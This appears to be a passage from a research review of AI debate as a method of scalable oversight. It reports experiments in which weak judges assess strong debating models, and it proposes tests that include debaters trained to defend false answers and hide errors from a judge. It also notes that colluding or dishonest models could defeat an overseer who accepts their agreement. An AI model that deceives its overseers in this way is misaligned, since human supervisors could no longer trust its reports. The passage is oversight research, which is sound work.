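Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the hardest questions in these experiments, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They took multiple-choice questions from three expert-level benchmarks and kept the 620 that exactly one of two strong models answered correctly. One pair of debaters was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker and answered only about 20% of the questions correctly by themselves.

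One study compared debate with a cooperative procedure called disagreement resolution. The two models try to find the exact point on which they differ, and either may adopt the other's answer after each turn. In debate, they have to keep their original answers for all five turns.

| How the judge decides | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading each model's independent argument | 57.0% |
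| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Most of the rise from 19.6% to 49.2% comes from narrowing several options down to two. One of the two answers is always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would score 50%. On average, the debates did not help these judges work out which model to believe, and the judges did better when they read the two arguments without any debate.

Something in the debates misled the judge on some of the hardest questions. With either pair of debaters, GPT-4o-mini was right after only about a third of the debates on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that covers more than 100 subjects.

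Disagreement resolution did better, but it hardly involves the judge. The two models nearly always ended up agreeing, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge who always sided with the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, more than any of the procedures achieved. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and say that a dishonest one would be a problem for both methods. If AI systems might be dishonest, an overseer who accepts whatever two of them agree on provides very little oversight.

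Their results by judge strength are more relevant. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the debaters, they added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone. The weakest judge was 6.3 points more accurate with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the other two were 3.7 and 2.8 points more accurate with debate.

Small judges do badly in several of these studies. Gemma 7B did better alone in 2024, Gemma-3-4B lost 25 points in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, and the critic made no difference to Qwen3-4B. This fits the 2018 debate paper's idea that a judge has to clear some threshold before debate helps, but it doesn't show that the threshold stays the same as debaters improve. Gemma-3-4B fell to chance with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, and we can't tell from these studies whether it would have done better or worse with weaker debaters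 arguing about the same statements.

### Why these results don't test the theorems

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes the setups in earlier experiments with language models as "inspired by" the theoretical protocols, and the description fits later experiments too. The debates last a few rounds, and nobody splits a claim into subclaims and follows one of them down to something the judge can check. The judge therefore has to weigh two whole arguments against each other. Barnes and her colleagues moved away from that kind of judging in 2020 because it had worked badly with people.

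The debaters are also far from optimal play. Developers train chatbots to be honest, and Jiang and colleagues note that such models often refuse to defend an answer they think is wrong. Carro and colleagues had to require their debaters to keep to a consistent position, because otherwise the two might have said the same thing in different words. In such debates, a judge may do well because the liar was bad at lying, or badly because the honest debater missed an argument that would have settled the matter.

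Training the debaters removes part of this problem. But Kenton and colleagues, who trained their debaters, point out that the judge and debaters had similar designs and training data. They warn that a gap between people and superhuman AI "may involve qualitatively different failure modes."

So the results, good or poor, neither confirm nor refute the theorems. The experiments test the version of debate that someone could use today, a short exchange between prompted models. That version sometimes helps and sometimes does harm, and so far the gap in ability between debaters and judge doesn't predict which on its own.

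### A design that would

A direct test would run one of the recursive protocols and check its predictions. For the protocol from October 2026, researchers could build a tree in which every claim rests on five studies that all support it, with a majority deciding. The sensitivity ρ is then 5/3. A tree with four levels has 625 claims at the bottom, few enough for experts to answer all of them. Alice would defend a false answer at the top and hide the errors as well as she can. If the assumptions hold, Bob's random choices should lead the judge to an error in at least one run out of eight, and a few hundred runs would show whether they do. A lower rate would mean that Alice's splits were unsound or that the judge was missing errors it was shown directly.

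The same setup can test what happens when the gap between judge and debaters widens. A weaker judge may need every bottom claim split once more. If the new level is like the others, the catch rate should fall to three fifths of what it was. If it falls much further, the weaker judge has a worse problem than slowness, such as misunderstanding the claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list a related open problem, which is to test whether the number of bits a judge has to read grows only logarithmically when the debaters are real language models.

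Testing the broader claim also requires better and better debaters.

1. Fix the judge, the rules and a set of questions that the judge can't answer alone, with no hidden text.
2. Take several generations of models, and train each of them to win debates in front of this judge.
3. For each generation, also train a debater whose only job is to defend false answers, so that the test doesn't depend on how willing ordinary models are to lie.
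4. Plot the judge's accuracy against the debaters' ability, alongside the results for consultancy and for the judge alone.
5. Repeat with other judges, including people.

If debate works however large the gap between debaters and judge, the accuracy of each judge above the threshold should hold steady or rise as the debaters get stronger. If a judge's accuracy rises and then falls, the turning point would show roughly how large a gap that judge can tolerate. Researchers would also have to report accuracy separately for the questions on which the judge is weakest, because a debater trained to lie will look for those questions and an average could hide the errors there.

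The main difficulty is finding questions with known answers that are still far beyond the judge. Mathematics offers some, because the proof checker Lean can establish which of two AI-written proofs is correct while the judge sees only an informal version of each. But one wrong step usually invalidates a proof, so mathematics would test debate on the kind of argument that suits it least. For questions that rest on evidence, researchers can use sandwiching, in which a non-expert judges models on a topic where human experts already know the answer. Sandwiching works only up to the level of the best experts, so researchers can't check the judge's verdicts on harder questions unless a proof checker can settle them.
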